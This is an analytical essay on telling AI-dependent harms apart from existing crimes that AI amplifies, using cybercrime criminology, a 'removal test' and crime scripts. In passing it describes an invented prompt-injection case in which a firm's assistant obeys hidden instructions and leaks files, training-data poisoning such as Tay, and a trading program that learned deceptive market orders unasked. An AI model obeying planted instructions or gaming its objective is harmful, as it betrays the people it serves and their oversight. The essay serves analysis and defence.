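# Separating harms that need AI from existing crimes that AI amplifies

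## The two kinds of cybercrime and why the distinction is applied to AI

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to commit a crime or do other harm, and the term also covers attacks on AI systems themselves. Some of the resulting harms could not happen without AI. Others are older offences, above all fraud, that AI makes cheaper to commit, more frequent or more convincing. Criminologists faced much the same problem a generation ago, when offenders began using computers and the internet. They divided cybercrime into cyber-dependent crime, which requires computers, and cyber-enabled crime, which computers only make easier. Researchers now apply a similar division to AI.

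Two invented cases show how the distinction helps a decision-maker. In the first, an offender uses a chatbot to write emails that appear to come from a firm's regular supplier and ask the accounts office to send the next payment to a different bank account. A clerk believes the message and pays. In the second, the firm runs an AI assistant that reads incoming documents and answers staff questions about them. An outsider sends in a document with hidden instructions, the assistant follows them, and confidential files leave the firm.

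A finance director who wants to stop the payment fraud has little reason to start with the chatbot. Offenders wrote such letters without AI for years, and the old remedy still works. Before anyone changes a supplier's bank details, someone calls the supplier on a number already on file. The call works however well the letter is written. AI may change how many letters arrive and how many get past a tired clerk, so the director has to ask whether staff can keep up with the existing check.

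In the assistant case, the same director would turn to whoever configured the assistant, because they decide which files it can open and whether it can send anything out without a person's approval. Teaching clerks to be suspicious would not help, because no clerk made a mistake. Switching the assistant off would end this particular problem, whereas taking the chatbot away from the fraudster would only slow the fraud down.

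Both cases have counterparts in the literature, though in general terms. Maras (2026), in *AI crime*, an article for the United Nations crime research institute UNICRI, describes offenders who get commercial chatbots to write scripts for investment fraud, and others who corrupt a model's training data or manipulate its inputs. Maras writes that "we don't really know" how common these crimes are. This uncertainty makes a sound way of sorting cases more important. Countries have no shared definitions or categories for AI crime, and the available information comes from criminal cases, press releases and news reports.

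### Where the terms came from

*Reconsidering Crime and Technology* (Lusthaus, 2024), a review of two decades of cybercrime research, traces the distinction to the security researcher Steven Furnell, who separated computer-assisted from computer-focused crimes in 2002. In a computer-assisted crime, such as fraud or theft, the computer plays a supporting part, and the offence either predates computers or could happen without them. Computer-focused crimes, such as hacking and viruses, arose from computer technology itself, and Furnell saw "no direct parallel in other sectors".

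The British criminologist David Wall preferred a spectrum. In *What are Cybercrimes?*, a short article from the winter of 2004/05, he placed offences along it by asking what would remain of each if the internet disappeared. Traditional crimes, in which offenders use a computer to find information or communicate, are at the near end. "Hybrid" crimes, in the middle, are old offences, such as fraud, for which networks have opened up worldwide opportunities. "True" cybercrimes, at the far end, exist only because the internet does. In *Policing Cybercrimes*, Wall (2007) recast these as three generations and gave spam as the model of a true cybercrime. Bulk unsolicited email is illegal in its own right in the United States, the European Union and elsewhere, and it would disappear without the internet.

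Wall classified cybercrimes this way for a practical reason. Existing law and police experience already cover most traditional and hybrid offences, so the legal difficulties with them mostly concern procedure. Police and legislators have much less law and experience to draw on for true cybercrimes.

The terms that stuck came from a British government review. McGuire and Dowling (2013), in *Cyber crime*, written for the Home Office, used cybercrime as an umbrella term for two kinds of offence. Cyber-dependent crimes are offences that "can only be committed by using a computer", a computer network or another "form of ICT" (information and communications technology). The review's examples are the spread of viruses and other malicious software, hacking, and distributed denial of service attacks, in which offenders flood internet servers to take down websites or network infrastructure. Cyber-enabled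 crimes are "traditional crimes that are increased in their scale or reach" through computers, computer networks or other ICT, and they "can still be committed without the use of ICT". Here the review covered three groups:

- fraud, including mass-marketing frauds, "phishing" emails and other scams, and online banking and e-commerce frauds;
- theft, including theft of personal information and identification-related data;
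- sexual offending against children, including grooming and the possession, creation or distribution of sexual imagery.

The words "scale or reach" in the Home Office definition make cyber-enabled crime depend on how much a computer adds to the crime, not just on whether one was used. A burglar who looks up an address online has used a computer, but it has hardly increased the scale or reach of the burglary. Wall would put this at the traditional end of the spectrum, and under the Home Office wording it barely counts as cyber-enabled. Similarly, a fraudster who asks a chatbot something that any search engine would have answered has used AI, but AI has added almost nothing to the fraud.

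In the review's chapter on cyber-dependent crime, McGuire and Dowling limit the category to offences against computers and networks "in their primary form" and treat what follows as a secondary outcome. In one of their cases, a man posed as a student, put password-capturing software on university computers and got into students' email accounts, where he identified linked bank accounts. Police found that fraudsters had later hit a number of those accounts. Under this rule, the intrusion is cyber-dependent and the fraud is a separate, cyber-enabled offence, although a victim would probably describe a single crime. Some criminologists object to the distinction for this reason, arguing that the two kinds fuse in practice.

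The Crown Prosecution Service (CPS), which prosecutes criminal cases in England and Wales, also distinguishes the two kinds of cybercrime, but it defines cyber-dependent crime more narrowly than the Home Office does. Its definition, quoted in *Exploring Cybercriminal Activities, Behaviors and Profiles* (Bada and Nurse, 2023), requires the device to be both the tool and the target of the crime. The Home Office definition requires only that the offence need a computer. Spam needs a computer, but its target is usually the reader, so it usually meets only the Home Office definition.

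Phishing has been classified even less consistently. Wall's 2004/05 article listed it among the true cybercrimes, while the later paper gives only online intellectual property theft and spam as examples. The Home Office review files it under fraud, and the European Commission, as Lusthaus points out, mentions it under two headings of the same definition. These differences come from how phishing is described, not from carelessness. It needs the internet if it is described as sending emails with links to fake bank websites, but not if it is described as tricking people into giving up information. An analyst sorting AI threats faces the same choice, and has to state which description they are using.

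The distinction helped the British government see which kind of cybercrime was reported more often. In 2012, Action Fraud, the national reporting centre, received 47,980 reports of cyber-enabled fraud, 35 per cent of all reports it received from the public and businesses. Computer misuse and extortion together accounted for 7,427 reports, about 5 per cent. These figures are partial, since police forces were still joining the scheme that year. Sentencing figures show a similar pattern. Between 2007 and 2012, 88 people were sentenced with a main offence under the Computer Misuse Act, compared with 45,687 for fraud and forgery of all kinds in the year to March 2012 alone. McGuire and Dowling warn against using the figure of 88 to measure hacking, because prosecutors also charge cyber offenders under other laws, such as the Fraud Act.

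### An old crime or a new one

The two categories reflect an older dispute over whether cybercrime is anything new. Wall argued in 1998 that much of it was too new to be described as old wine in new bottles, and suggested "new wine, but no bottles!" instead. Grabosky replied in *Virtual Criminality* (2001) that it was "basically the same as the terrestrial crime with which we are familiar". On this view, the technology may be more efficient than any before it, but criminologists can still explain crimes such as fraud with the theories they already have.

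Majid Yar tested that claim using routine activity theory in a 2005 article, *The Novelty of 'Cybercrime'*, which opens the collection *Crime and Deviance in Cyberspace* (2017). The theory holds that a crime occurs when someone willing to offend meets a suitable target at a time and place where no capable guardian is watching. Targets and guardians carry over to the internet fairly well, but time and place do not, because an online offender can reach people anywhere at any moment, including thousands at once. Yar concluded that cybercrime has a qualified claim to be a new form of crime. He also restated Furnell's distinction in an easily reused form, as whether the technology is a contingent or a necessary element of the offence, but thought the distinction was of limited use to criminologists.

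Later evidence has mostly supported Grabosky. Lusthaus reviewed research on profit-driven offenders and found that they rely heavily on familiar methods and local ties. Nigerian email scams, for example, descend directly from scams that fraudsters ran by paper letter. But the research does not refute Yar's point about reach. An old kind of offence can do far more damage once one person can try it on thousands of people, and for someone responsible for protecting those people, the added damage may matter more than whether the offence is new.

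### Carrying the division over to AI

Claims about AI and crime now draw the same distinction. Maras writes that criminals use AI to work more efficiently, extend their reach, hide their activity and enter illicit markets once closed to them. These all concern how well or how widely people commit crimes, so they fall on the cyber-enabled side of the old debate. Other writers classify crimes by the role AI plays. *A Criminology of Machines* (2025) describes Hayward and Maas's 2021 scheme, which distinguishes crimes with, against and by AI. Maras takes Wall's categories (crimes against, using and in the machine) and adds crimes by the machine. These are offences by autonomous AI systems, which Maras treats as still to come. They fall outside misuse in the ordinary sense, which has a human offender.

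None of these schemes quite separates harms that need AI from those that do not. Maras classes both malware that offenders develop with AI's help and the poisoning of an AI model's training data as crimes against the machine. Both are cyber-dependent, as neither could exist without computers. But only the poisoning needs AI, since offenders were writing malware long before chatbots.

The analysis of AI therefore needs its own pair of terms. An AI-dependent harm is one that could not occur if no AI system existed. An AI-amplified crime is an existing offence that AI makes cheaper, more frequent, more successful or wider in reach. Since AI runs on computers, any AI-dependent offence is also cyber-dependent, but many cyber-dependent offences are only AI-amplified. Treating "cyber-dependent" as "needs AI" would wrongly attribute a lot of ordinary hacking to AI.

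Confusing the two kinds of cybercrime can affect where institutions put people and money. ITPro's *Law enforcement needs to fight fire with fire on AI threats* reports that research from the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, found a substantial acceleration in AI-enabled crime, particularly financial crime, phishing and romance scams. The institute wants a dedicated AI Crime Taskforce, which Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* says would sit within the National Crime Agency's National Cyber Crime Unit. Central coordination makes sense, but these offences are mostly fraud, and a taskforce made up only of hacking specialists would lack the investigators who know them best.

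### Four working terms

Sorting a harm into one of these two categories identifies the kind of problem it is, but describing its size and what to do about it requires four more terms.

A threat model states who the offender is, what they want, whom they target and how they would cause harm. One example is a lone fraudster with no technical training who wants money from small firms and sends their accounts offices fake supplier emails. That description is specific enough to test or dispute, whereas "criminals could use chatbots" is too vague to be a threat model.

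The baseline is what the same offender could do with the tools available without the AI system under assessment. For the lone fraudster, that might be twenty passable emails a day written by hand. Analysts choose different baselines for different questions. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) models nine kinds of cyberattack. Its baseline is attackers who make little or no use of AI, with their capabilities estimated from threat intelligence, past cases and expert review. That baseline suits the question of how AI as a whole has affected cybercrime. A company deciding whether to release another chatbot needs a baseline that includes the chatbots fraudsters already have.

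Uplift is how much an AI system increases what an offender can do over a baseline. Suppose the fraudster manages 20 emails a day by hand, 200 with an existing free chatbot and 220 with a new one. The new chatbot's uplift is 200 emails a day over writing by hand, but only 20 over the existing chatbot. Both figures are correct, so readers need to know the baseline to interpret either one.

A safeguard is any measure that prevents, detects or limits misuse, whether inside the AI system or outside it. Examples include a chatbot's refusal to write the email and the clerk's phone call to the supplier. Safeguards outside the AI system have a long history in crime prevention. In *Bridging Information Security and Environmental Criminology Research to Better Mitigate Cybercrime*, Ife, Davies and colleagues (2019) give fences, gates and locks, along with passwords, antivirus software and firewalls,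 as examples of "target hardening", which means making a target more difficult to attack. Murray and colleagues hope that defenders will use estimates of where AI gives attackers the most uplift to decide which safeguards to put in place first.

An analyst's work on a threat follows from these terms, and each step uses the one before. The analyst first writes down the threat model and asks whether the harm needs AI or whether AI only amplifies it. The analyst then breaks the offence into stages, since AI may help a great deal with one and not at all with another, and decides what uplift to estimate and at which stage. To get evidence for the estimate, the analyst picks an evaluation that fits the threat and compares its result with what offenders actually do, because volunteers in a test are not criminals. Safeguards come next, at the stages where they will prevent the most harm. The law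 comes last, because lawmakers can hardly judge whether they need a new offence until someone has shown them what existing offences don't cover.

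## Sorting a threat by asking what remains without AI

The removal test sorts offences by what would remain of them without AI. Wall applied the same idea to the internet, calling it an "elimination test" in the 2004/05 article and a "transformation test" in 2007. Without the internet, spam would disappear, while a worldwide fraud would continue at a lower volume and in fewer countries.

### Running the test

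The analyst first describes the harm and the offence separately. The harm is what the victim suffers, such as a firm losing a payment. The offence is what someone does to cause it, such as deceiving the firm's accounts clerk. Neither description should mention AI, because that would make AI necessary by definition. Nobody can send "AI-written supplier emails" without AI, but the analyst can still ask whether someone could deceive a clerk into paying the wrong account without it.

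The next step is to ask what the offender knows, how much time and money they have, who helps them and what they could buy. Wall did not include this step because he was classifying offences, and it hardly matters who sends spam.

The analyst then removes AI both as the offender's tool and as a possible target. Offenders may attack AI as well as use it, and in that case removing it removes the target. The analyst also allows for offenders adapting. Wall assumed that criminals who lost their computers would go back to other ways of finding information and communicating. An analyst who assumes that a fraudster without a chatbot would do nothing will overstate what AI contributes.

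Deciding how much AI to remove is harder than it looks, because everyday technologies also rely on it. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018) lists machine translation, spam filters and search engines among them. Removing all AI therefore takes away the fraudster's chatbot, the translation tool and search engine that might have replaced it, and the clerk's spam filter. An analyst who calls a harm AI-dependent must remove all of these, because the claim is that the harm would not exist without AI. An analyst who only wants to know about chatbots should remove only chatbots and say so in the analysis.

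Last, the analyst records what is left without AI, which may be nothing, a smaller or less successful version of the offence, or much the same offence. For the lone fraudster who writes to small firms, the record might read: "A fraudster with no technical training deceives clerks into paying the wrong account. Without chatbots, the fraudster sends about 20 emails a day instead of 200. The fraud continues, so it is AI-amplified. December 2026." Changing the date or the wording of the offence can reverse the verdict.

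### Nobody could do it, or this offender could not

Practical dependence means that a harm is possible without AI, but not for the offender in question. Suppose someone who cannot program gets a chatbot to produce malicious software. Without the chatbot, skilled people would still write malicious software, but this person would not. Dependence in principle is the much stronger claim that nobody could cause the harm without AI, however skilled or well funded.

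Claims that AI lowers barriers to crime are nearly always about practical dependence, even when they sound stronger. UNICRI's *Cybercrime in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) states that cybercriminals no longer need language, design or programming skills, because chatbots will supply the text, images and web pages. If so, more people can now run phishing campaigns, but people who had those skills, or worked with someone who did, were already running them. A practically dependent harm is therefore still an AI-amplified crime, because AI lets more people commit an existing offence.

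Whether a particular novice needs AI also depends on what they can buy. Hayward and Maas (2026), in *Inteligência Artificial e Crime*, a Portuguese translation of their 2021 article, describe Blackshades, a software package that contained no AI. For $40, payable through PayPal, it let buyers with no technical skill spy on people and deploy ransomware, which locks victims out of their files until they pay. It was easy to obtain in 2014, and sales stopped only after a large international police operation. A novice then needed neither hacking skills nor a chatbot. So "could not" has to mean that this offender could not have committed the crime without AI, given the money, time and contacts they would plausibly have. To judge that, an analyst has to look at criminal markets as well as the offender's own abilities, and two careful analysts may well reach different answers.

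If a harm depends on AI in principle, securing or switching off the AI system ends it. If the dependence is only practical, a chatbot that refuses to help novices doesn't stop the experts, and the benefit depends on how many novices there are and how much damage each would do. That benefit can still be large, particularly when the harm is rare and catastrophic, because one more capable offender may matter more than a million more phishing emails. This is why some AI companies' risk thresholds concern models that let a novice do what only experts can do today.

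### What the published classifications are for

Several researchers and agencies have classified AI crime, but mainly for other purposes. None of their schemes is quite suited to separating harms that need AI from existing crimes that AI amplifies.

Brundage and colleagues made their forecast in a report that grew out of a February 2017 workshop in Oxford. It covered technology that existed then or seemed plausible within five years. They expected AI to expand existing threats, introduce new ones and change the typical character of threats. By expansion they meant that more people could carry out an attack, more often and against more targets, which is close to the idea of AI-amplified crime.

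The "new threats" in *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2018) depend on AI to different degrees. Some exploit weaknesses that only AI systems have, so they depend on AI in principle. Others use AI for tasks that are impractical for people, and these vary in how much they need it. The report argues that no team of humans could realistically choose the flight path of every drone in a swarm, which comes close to dependence in principle. It counts voice imitation as new because most people cannot mimic others' voices realistically, but some people can, so this threat depends on AI only in practice.

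Hayward and Maas, writing for criminologists, sorted crimes by the part AI plays in them. They contrast this with *Artificial Intelligence Crime* (King, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2019), which covers areas of crime such as drug trafficking, fraud and sexual offences. Sorting by AI's role is a good way to show a discipline where its new research problems lie. But Hayward and Maas's class of crimes with AI includes both expanded threats and new ones, so an analyst who knows a crime belongs there still does not know what would remain of it without AI.

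*The New Actor* (Tong, 2025) uses much the same classes but groups them differently. It treats both crimes with AI and crimes against AI as an evolution of cybercrime, because in both a human forms the intent, takes the profit and bears the legal consequences. The removal test separates the two, since an attack on an AI system could not happen without AI. Tong's grouping would be more useful to a prosecutor deciding whom to charge.

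Maras wants countries to count AI crime the same way and sees shared definitions and categories as the first step. Building on Wall's categories makes sense because criminologists and police already know them. But a fabricated sexual image can fall under crimes using the machine, when someone uses it to harass or blackmail the person shown, and under crimes in the machine, when the content itself is illegal. Anyone counting cases would need a rule for images that fit both.

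The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) writes for organisations that build or use AI. The generative AI volume of its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024) lists twelve risks "unique to or exacerbated by" systems that generate text, images and other content, but it does not mark which are unique and which are exacerbated. Some of the wording suggests amplification, such as "eased production" of abusive imagery and "lowered barriers" to hacking. However, the entry on information security combines those lowered barriers with a larger "attack surface", meaning more points at which an attacker can strike, including a model's own training data. Without AI there would be less hacking and no attacks on models. Combining the two does little harm to a company's risk manager, who has to deal with both. In a footnote, NIST gives the reasoning behind the removal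 test, which is that the notion of harm presumes a baseline scenario that the AI makes worse.

*FALC* (Staeves, Jaisinghani and colleagues, 2026), a guide to the traces that AI systems leave behind, notes that AI appears in criminal cases as a tool, as a target and as a source of evidence. Its usefulness as evidence doesn't show whether a crime depended on AI, since a suspect's chatbot history might help to solve a burglary in which AI played no part.

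An analyst can collect candidate threats from any of these lists, but then has to run the test on each one.

### Attacks on AI systems

The clearest AI-dependent harms come from attacks on AI systems. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) calls these attacks malicious abuse, as opposed to malicious use, in which someone uses AI to harm others. Brundage and colleagues argued that the weaknesses these attacks exploit differ from ordinary software flaws, because AI systems can fail in ways that no human would. In their example, changing a few pixels in a picture of a stop sign might make a self-driving car take it for something else, though any driver would still recognise it.

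The subject has grown enough that NIST is drafting a common vocabulary for it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Hamin, 2026) sorts attacks by the stage of a system's life in which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. The draft came out on 9 November and is open for comments until 18 December. NIST (2026) describes the draft's focus as attacks on agentic systems, meaning AI that takes actions as well as answering questions.

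The firm whose AI assistant obeyed hidden instructions in a document suffered an attack of this kind. Without the assistant, those instructions would be a few odd lines of text that a clerk would ignore or report. However skilled the attacker, there would be no assistant to hijack, so the hijacking depends on AI in principle. The firm's loss of confidential files is less clearly AI-dependent, because the theft of company files in general does not need AI. Thieves stole files before AI assistants existed, by bribing staff or breaking into networks, and a determined thief would go back to those methods.

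Tampering with training data also requires AI, because there must be a system that learns from the data. Hayward and Maas give the example of Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that Twitter users made racist within a day by flooding it with far-right language.

In these cases, though, a harm that needs AI can involve an offence that does not, or no offence at all. Someone who breaks into a company's servers to alter a dataset commits unauthorised modification of computer material, which Wall had already listed among crimes against the machine. That offence needs computers but not AI, although the damage to the model needs AI. The Twitter users did not break into any system, so they may have caused a harm without committing an offence.

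People rely on data too, which weakens the verdict on training data. If falsified medical records also mislead a doctor who reads them directly, part of the harm would remain without any model. To work out what happened in a particular case, Staeves and colleagues suggest looking for evidence in stored copies of the raw and partly prepared data, and in the access logs of the servers that held them.

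### Cloned voices and fabricated images

In March 2019 criminals used voice-imitation software to copy a chief executive's voice and phoned a director at a subsidiary of a British energy company, who transferred $243,000 to them. Impersonation fraud is AI-amplified, because con artists posed as bosses and relatives long before anyone could clone a voice. For nearly all offenders in practice, only a convincing copy of one particular person's voice depends on AI. Hayward and Maas count fakes like this among the new threats that lie beyond the reach of human actors, but that description is too strong for the fraud as a whole.

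Classifying voice-cloning fraud as an existing crime is least certain when the voice persuades the victim. Hayward and Maas mention software that could clone a voice from only a minute of recorded speech, whereas a fraudster would struggle to find an impressionist who could imitate a stranger's grandchild. If the grandparent would have hung up on any other voice, that particular loss might not have happened without AI.

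It may also be unclear whether the caller used AI at all. In grandparent frauds, the caller claims that a grandchild is in jail or has had an accident and needs money. Maras describes only suspected uses of AI, in which victims report hearing a loved one scream or ask for help. Frightened people can mistake a stranger's voice for one they know. If the caller used no AI, there is no AI to remove, and the analyst should say so before giving any verdict.

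Fabricated sexual images are also AI-amplified, because people with editing skills were already putting one person's face on another person's body. AI made this much easier. In June 2019 an app called DeepNude, which altered photographs of clothed women so that they appeared naked, went on sale for $50. It left the market soon afterwards amid widespread protest. A report from the same year, cited by Hayward and Maas, found that 96 per cent of 14,600 deepfake videos online were pornography made without the consent of the person shown. Someone with no editing skills who wants to humiliate a former partner may well depend on such tools.

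The comparison with photo editing holds best for still pictures. Before AI, a convincing fake video of a private individual would have taken skill and money that hardly any harasser had, so in practice almost all harassers need AI to make one. Calling an offence "amplified" does not make it less serious, since the person shown suffers the same exposure whichever tool made the picture. In 2025 police in 19 countries took part in Operation Cumberland, which Maras reports led to numerous arrests over a platform for AI-generated child sexual abuse material. This is an old category of crime, though countries differ in how far their laws cover fabricated images.

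### One person and thousands of conversations

Offenders now use multilingual chatbots to manage several romance-scam victims at once, according to *AI, the Evolution and Responses to Crime*, Lawal and Jones's summary of a workshop that the Alan Turing Institute helped to run. Mass contact is not new. Wall observed that the internet lets one person reach many people at once and run a complex crime alone from start to finish. But a romance scam needs a fitting reply to each person, perhaps for months, which bulk email can't provide because it sends everyone the same message.

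Offenders used to have to choose between reaching many people and tailoring messages to each one. Generic phishing made money through volume despite very low success rates, while tailored messages worked better but took skilled labour. Hayward and Maas cite research that found tailored phishing up to four times as effective. Brundage and colleagues expected AI to ease this trade-off, and a chatbot that can hold thousands of separate conversations does so.

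A romance scam in which one person holds thousands of conversations at once is better classified as AI-amplified. Nobody could type fast enough to do this without AI, but that describes how the offender works more than it describes the crime. The victims experience an ordinary romance scam, and a group with enough staff could deceive just as many of them without AI.

The test is weakest where labour costs decide whether a crime is profitable. Suppose, with invented figures, that each scam conversation takes ten hours of work at £3 an hour, and that one target in 20 pays £400. A conversation then costs £30 and brings in £20 on average, so a group would lose money on these targets. If a chatbot can hold the same conversation for £1, the average profit is £19. Brundage and colleagues anticipated this effect, writing that attackers might find it worthwhile to go after targets that had not made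 sense before. Without AI, these people would be safe because deceiving them costs too much, but the same scam would continue against richer victims.

### An agent that offends without instruction

An AI agent that breaks the law on its owner's orders is easy to classify. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) imagines a user who asks an agent to help rob a bank. The agent makes the plan and hires people for the physical tasks, some of whom may not know they are part of a robbery. The user is the offender, and bank robbery existed before AI. If nobody gave such an order, there may be no offender to name, so the test cannot get past its second step.

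Hayward and Maas present a program that a group of artists released on illegal online markets as a clear example of a crime by AI. The program bought a random item each week, and its purchases included ecstasy pills. Swiss police seized the computer in 2015. A note in the translation adds that the authorities accused both the artists and the program, and withdrew the charges three months later. Maras expects machines to commit crimes only in the future, and the Swiss case hardly contradicts that, because the artists had sent the program to shop in a place that sold drugs.

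A 2016 trading experiment, which Hayward and Maas also describe, fits better. A program learned by trial and error to profit by placing deceptive buy orders, a form of market manipulation that nobody had asked for. This is close to specification gaming, which *Deviant Machines* (2026) defines as satisfying the letter of an objective while defeating its intent.

Without AI, this conduct disappears, because no human wanted it done and none would take the program's place. In that sense it is AI-dependent. However, human traders also manipulate markets, so the offence, broadly described, would remain. The conduct may also not be an offence at all. *A Criminology of Machines* distinguishes deviant machine behaviour, which departs from accepted norms, from behaviour that breaks a rule of any kind and behaviour that breaks the criminal law. Two agents that collude to distort prices in an online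 marketplace, without explicit illegality, are only deviant.

When an AI agent causes the harm, the analyst should look for the people who set its goal, gave it access to accounts or markets, and kept it running after the first signs of trouble. Hayward and Maas warn that an offender could use an agent as a shield. If someone intended the result, the case is ordinary misuse, and the test applies with that person as the offender. If nobody did, the analyst should count the case as a system failure, perhaps a negligent one, and not as misuse.

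### How the answer changes

Whether an offence needs AI depends on how the analyst describes it, as with phishing, which criminologists have classified in different ways. If the offence is described only as "theft", AI is never necessary, and hacking does not even require a computer. If the description includes every detail of the method, any offence committed with AI needs it, since nobody could commit a fraud with a particular chatbot if that chatbot did not exist.

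A workable rule is to describe the offence at the level of detail that suits the decision to be made. A bank deciding whether to keep accepting a customer's voice as proof of identity should describe the threat as a caller passing for the customer by voice. A police force deciding how many fraud investigators to hire should describe it as impersonation fraud. The bank may conclude that AI has created its problem, while the police force may conclude that AI has enlarged an old one, and both can be right. When it is unclear who will use the answer, an analyst can report two verdicts, each with the description it is based on.

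The answer also depends on the year in which the question is asked. Wall's offenders of 2004 could fall back on the telephone without the internet, but many phone calls now travel over the internet, so part of that fallback would be lost too. Something similar could happen with AI. A group that has replaced its staff with chatbots would need time to hire and train people again, and the longer it has relied on chatbots, the more it would lose without them.

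The baseline also changes over time. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues described realistic voice imitation as a recent advance that companies were starting to sell. An analyst will find that a new voice program has a large effect compared with the tools of 2018, but perhaps a small one compared with those of 2025.

Findings about how much AI adds to a threat go out of date as models improve. In 2024 NIST reported recent research in which language models gave minimal help with planning biological attacks beyond what a search engine offered, but it limited that conclusion to the models available at the time of the research. Models have become far more capable since then, so applying the conclusion to today's systems would require new tests. Hayward and Maas added a similar warning to the 2026 translation of their text, noting that they wrote the original in 2020, before many rapid advances in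 AI.

Threats are hardest to sort when AI increases a crime so much that it looks like a different kind of crime. Writers who look at the same crimes disagree about whether AI changes their nature or only their scale. *Unintentional Consequences* (2025) holds that new technology often amplifies what people were already inclined to do, as the telephone amplified existing social patterns without altering them. UNICRI maintains that in two years AI has altered both the "nature and magnitude" of cybercrime, and *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* also expects misuse to change in kind as well as in degree. The removal test is biased towards the first view. It classes an offence as "amplified" as long as some smaller version would remain without AI, whether AI has doubled the number of victims or multiplied it by a thousand. Brundage and colleagues had a category for the changes this test misses.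 They expected attacks to become more effective, more finely targeted and harder to trace, without necessarily being new.

One sensible place to draw the line is where the existing response stops working. A fraud squad that investigates 200 cases a year can absorb 250. If it receives 20,000, it has to do something different, such as getting banks to stop suspicious payments before the money leaves, even if every case is an ordinary fraud. Wall similarly described internet scams as fairly minor individually but serious because of their volume. The line then depends on the defenders as much as on the crime, since an increase that overwhelms a small police force might barely affect a bank with automatic checks. An analyst should therefore record the estimated size of the change beside the verdict and say whose response it would overwhelm.

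A single verdict on an offence can also hide differences between its parts. In a romance scam, a chatbot may write every message, but the offender still needs an account to receive the money and may get one the same way offenders did before AI.

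## Breaking an offence into steps with crime scripts

Lusthaus argues that because some offences combine old and new methods, the difference between cyber-dependent and cyber-enabled crime "may be illusory in practice", and that it may be time to abandon it. The division between AI-dependent harms and AI-amplified crimes copies the older one, so the objection applies to it too.

Spreading software that steals from bank accounts is a cyber-dependent crime, since nobody can do it without computers, but offenders profit only after machines are infected and someone collects the money. In 2023 Lusthaus and four co-authors published an analysis of ten criminal networks. The malware schemes had three main parts. One group wrote and maintained the software, another infected computers, and a third dealt with the proceeds. The third group was often a hierarchy, in which a leader and several lieutenants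 ran money mules, people who receive stolen money and pass it on. Some offenders in these schemes seem to have had no technical background. A Dutch study from 2017 found people with a history of other financial crime carrying out parts of malware attacks. Lusthaus and colleagues concluded that, where offenders are after profit, "pure cyber-dependent crimes may rarely exist".

In 2021, Porcedda and Wall described a related pattern, which they call a cascade. A cyber-dependent crime upstream, such as the theft of a company's customer records, leads to other crimes downstream, such as frauds against those customers. Some of the later crimes are cyber-enabled, and others are only cyber-assisted, as when a burglar looks up an address online. The ten networks combined technical and non-technical work in a single scheme, whereas a cascade is a series of separate offences, and the people who commit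 the later ones may never have met the original thief.

Researchers also disagree about which crimes are cyber-dependent and which are cyber-enabled. Wall, the Home Office and the European Commission had already classified phishing differently. *Cybercrime Investigators are Users Too!* (Nouh, Nurse and colleagues, 2019) lists it with denial of service attacks as computer-dependent, but puts fraud and data theft by social engineering under computer-enabled crime. Social engineering means manipulating people into giving something away, which is the aim of most phishing emails. *Email Babel* (Bernard-Jones, Onaolapo and Stringhini, 2017) reverses the Home Office's labels, giving bank fraud as its example of a cyber-dependent crime and a distributed denial of service attack as its example of a cyber-enabled one. The reversal doesn't affect the experiment, but anyone who pooled findings on "cyber-dependent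 crime" from several papers could mix bank fraud with viruses.

Lusthaus grants that the distinction may still be useful to lawmakers, who can isolate the parts of cybercrime that look new and check whether existing law covers them. Lusthaus calls this a tactical decision and compares it with RICO, the American racketeering statute of 1970, which gave prosecutors new ways to pursue the Mafia. A new offence can likewise be useful even if the behaviour behind it is old.

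The evidence supports the first half of this critique better than the second. The ten networks show that profitable schemes mix technical and non-technical work, but the researchers could still tell the parts apart, describing a malware team, an infection team and a money team. The cascade model relies on the disputed categories to label each crime in the chain. The evidence also concerns offenders who want money, whereas someone who knocks a website offline over a grudge needs no money mules. Lusthaus could reply that a grudge is as old a motive as any other.

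The critique is most convincing about the problems caused by sorting whole offences. Lusthaus reports that in some jurisdictions, cybercrime units take the cyber-dependent cases and leave online fraud to conventional teams, which often avoid cyber investigations. But a scheme that uses malware to steal from bank accounts needs both kinds of investigator. An analyst can avoid much of this trouble by sorting the steps of an offence instead of the whole offence.

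### How a crime script works

Criminologists already had a method for dividing offences into steps. In *The Procedural Analysis of Offending and Its Relevance for Situational Prevention* (1994), Derek Cornish wanted to help practitioners of situational crime prevention, who try to make particular crimes harder, riskier or less rewarding rather than change offenders' characters. They often had only fragments of information about how a crime happened, and they tended to concentrate on a few moments, such as the choice of a target. Cornish wanted them to look at everything that came before and after those moments.

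Crime scripts start from the rational choice perspective, which Cornish had developed with Ronald Clarke in the 1980s. This perspective treats offenders as people who make decisions in pursuit of a goal and respond to effort, risk and reward. A crime that looks impulsive may follow a routine the offender has practised until it needs little thought.

To describe such routines, Cornish borrowed the idea of a script from cognitive science. In the 1970s Roger Schank and Robert Abelson had proposed that people store their knowledge of everyday procedures in a form like a theatre script. In their restaurant example, a customer enters, waits for a table, gets the menu, orders, eats, gets the bill, pays and leaves. The script also has roles, such as the waiter, and props, such as the menu. A burglary or a car theft has scenes, roles, props and locations too, though some of the people involved have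 not agreed to take part.

Cornish gave analysts a general list of scenes for breaking down any crime. The offender prepares, often somewhere else, then enters the setting, waits for suitable conditions or creates them, and takes the actions that lead up to the crime. The main action and its aftermath follow, and then the offender leaves. Cornish tried the list on a mugging in an underground railway. The list is mainly useful for finding gaps in what analysts know. An analyst who has plenty of information about the main action but none about the preparation will see that the preparation is missing and know what to ask next.

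Scripts vary in how specific they are. In Cornish's example, theft of property includes robbery, robbery includes robbery from a person, and one form of that is the underground mugging. Cornish called the most specific level a track. The restaurant script also has tracks, since customers order and pay differently in a cafeteria. Cornish advised analysts to start from one real crime and generalise slowly, because a script for "theft" would miss the details that make a particular theft preventable. "AI-enabled fraud" is too broad for a script for the same reason.

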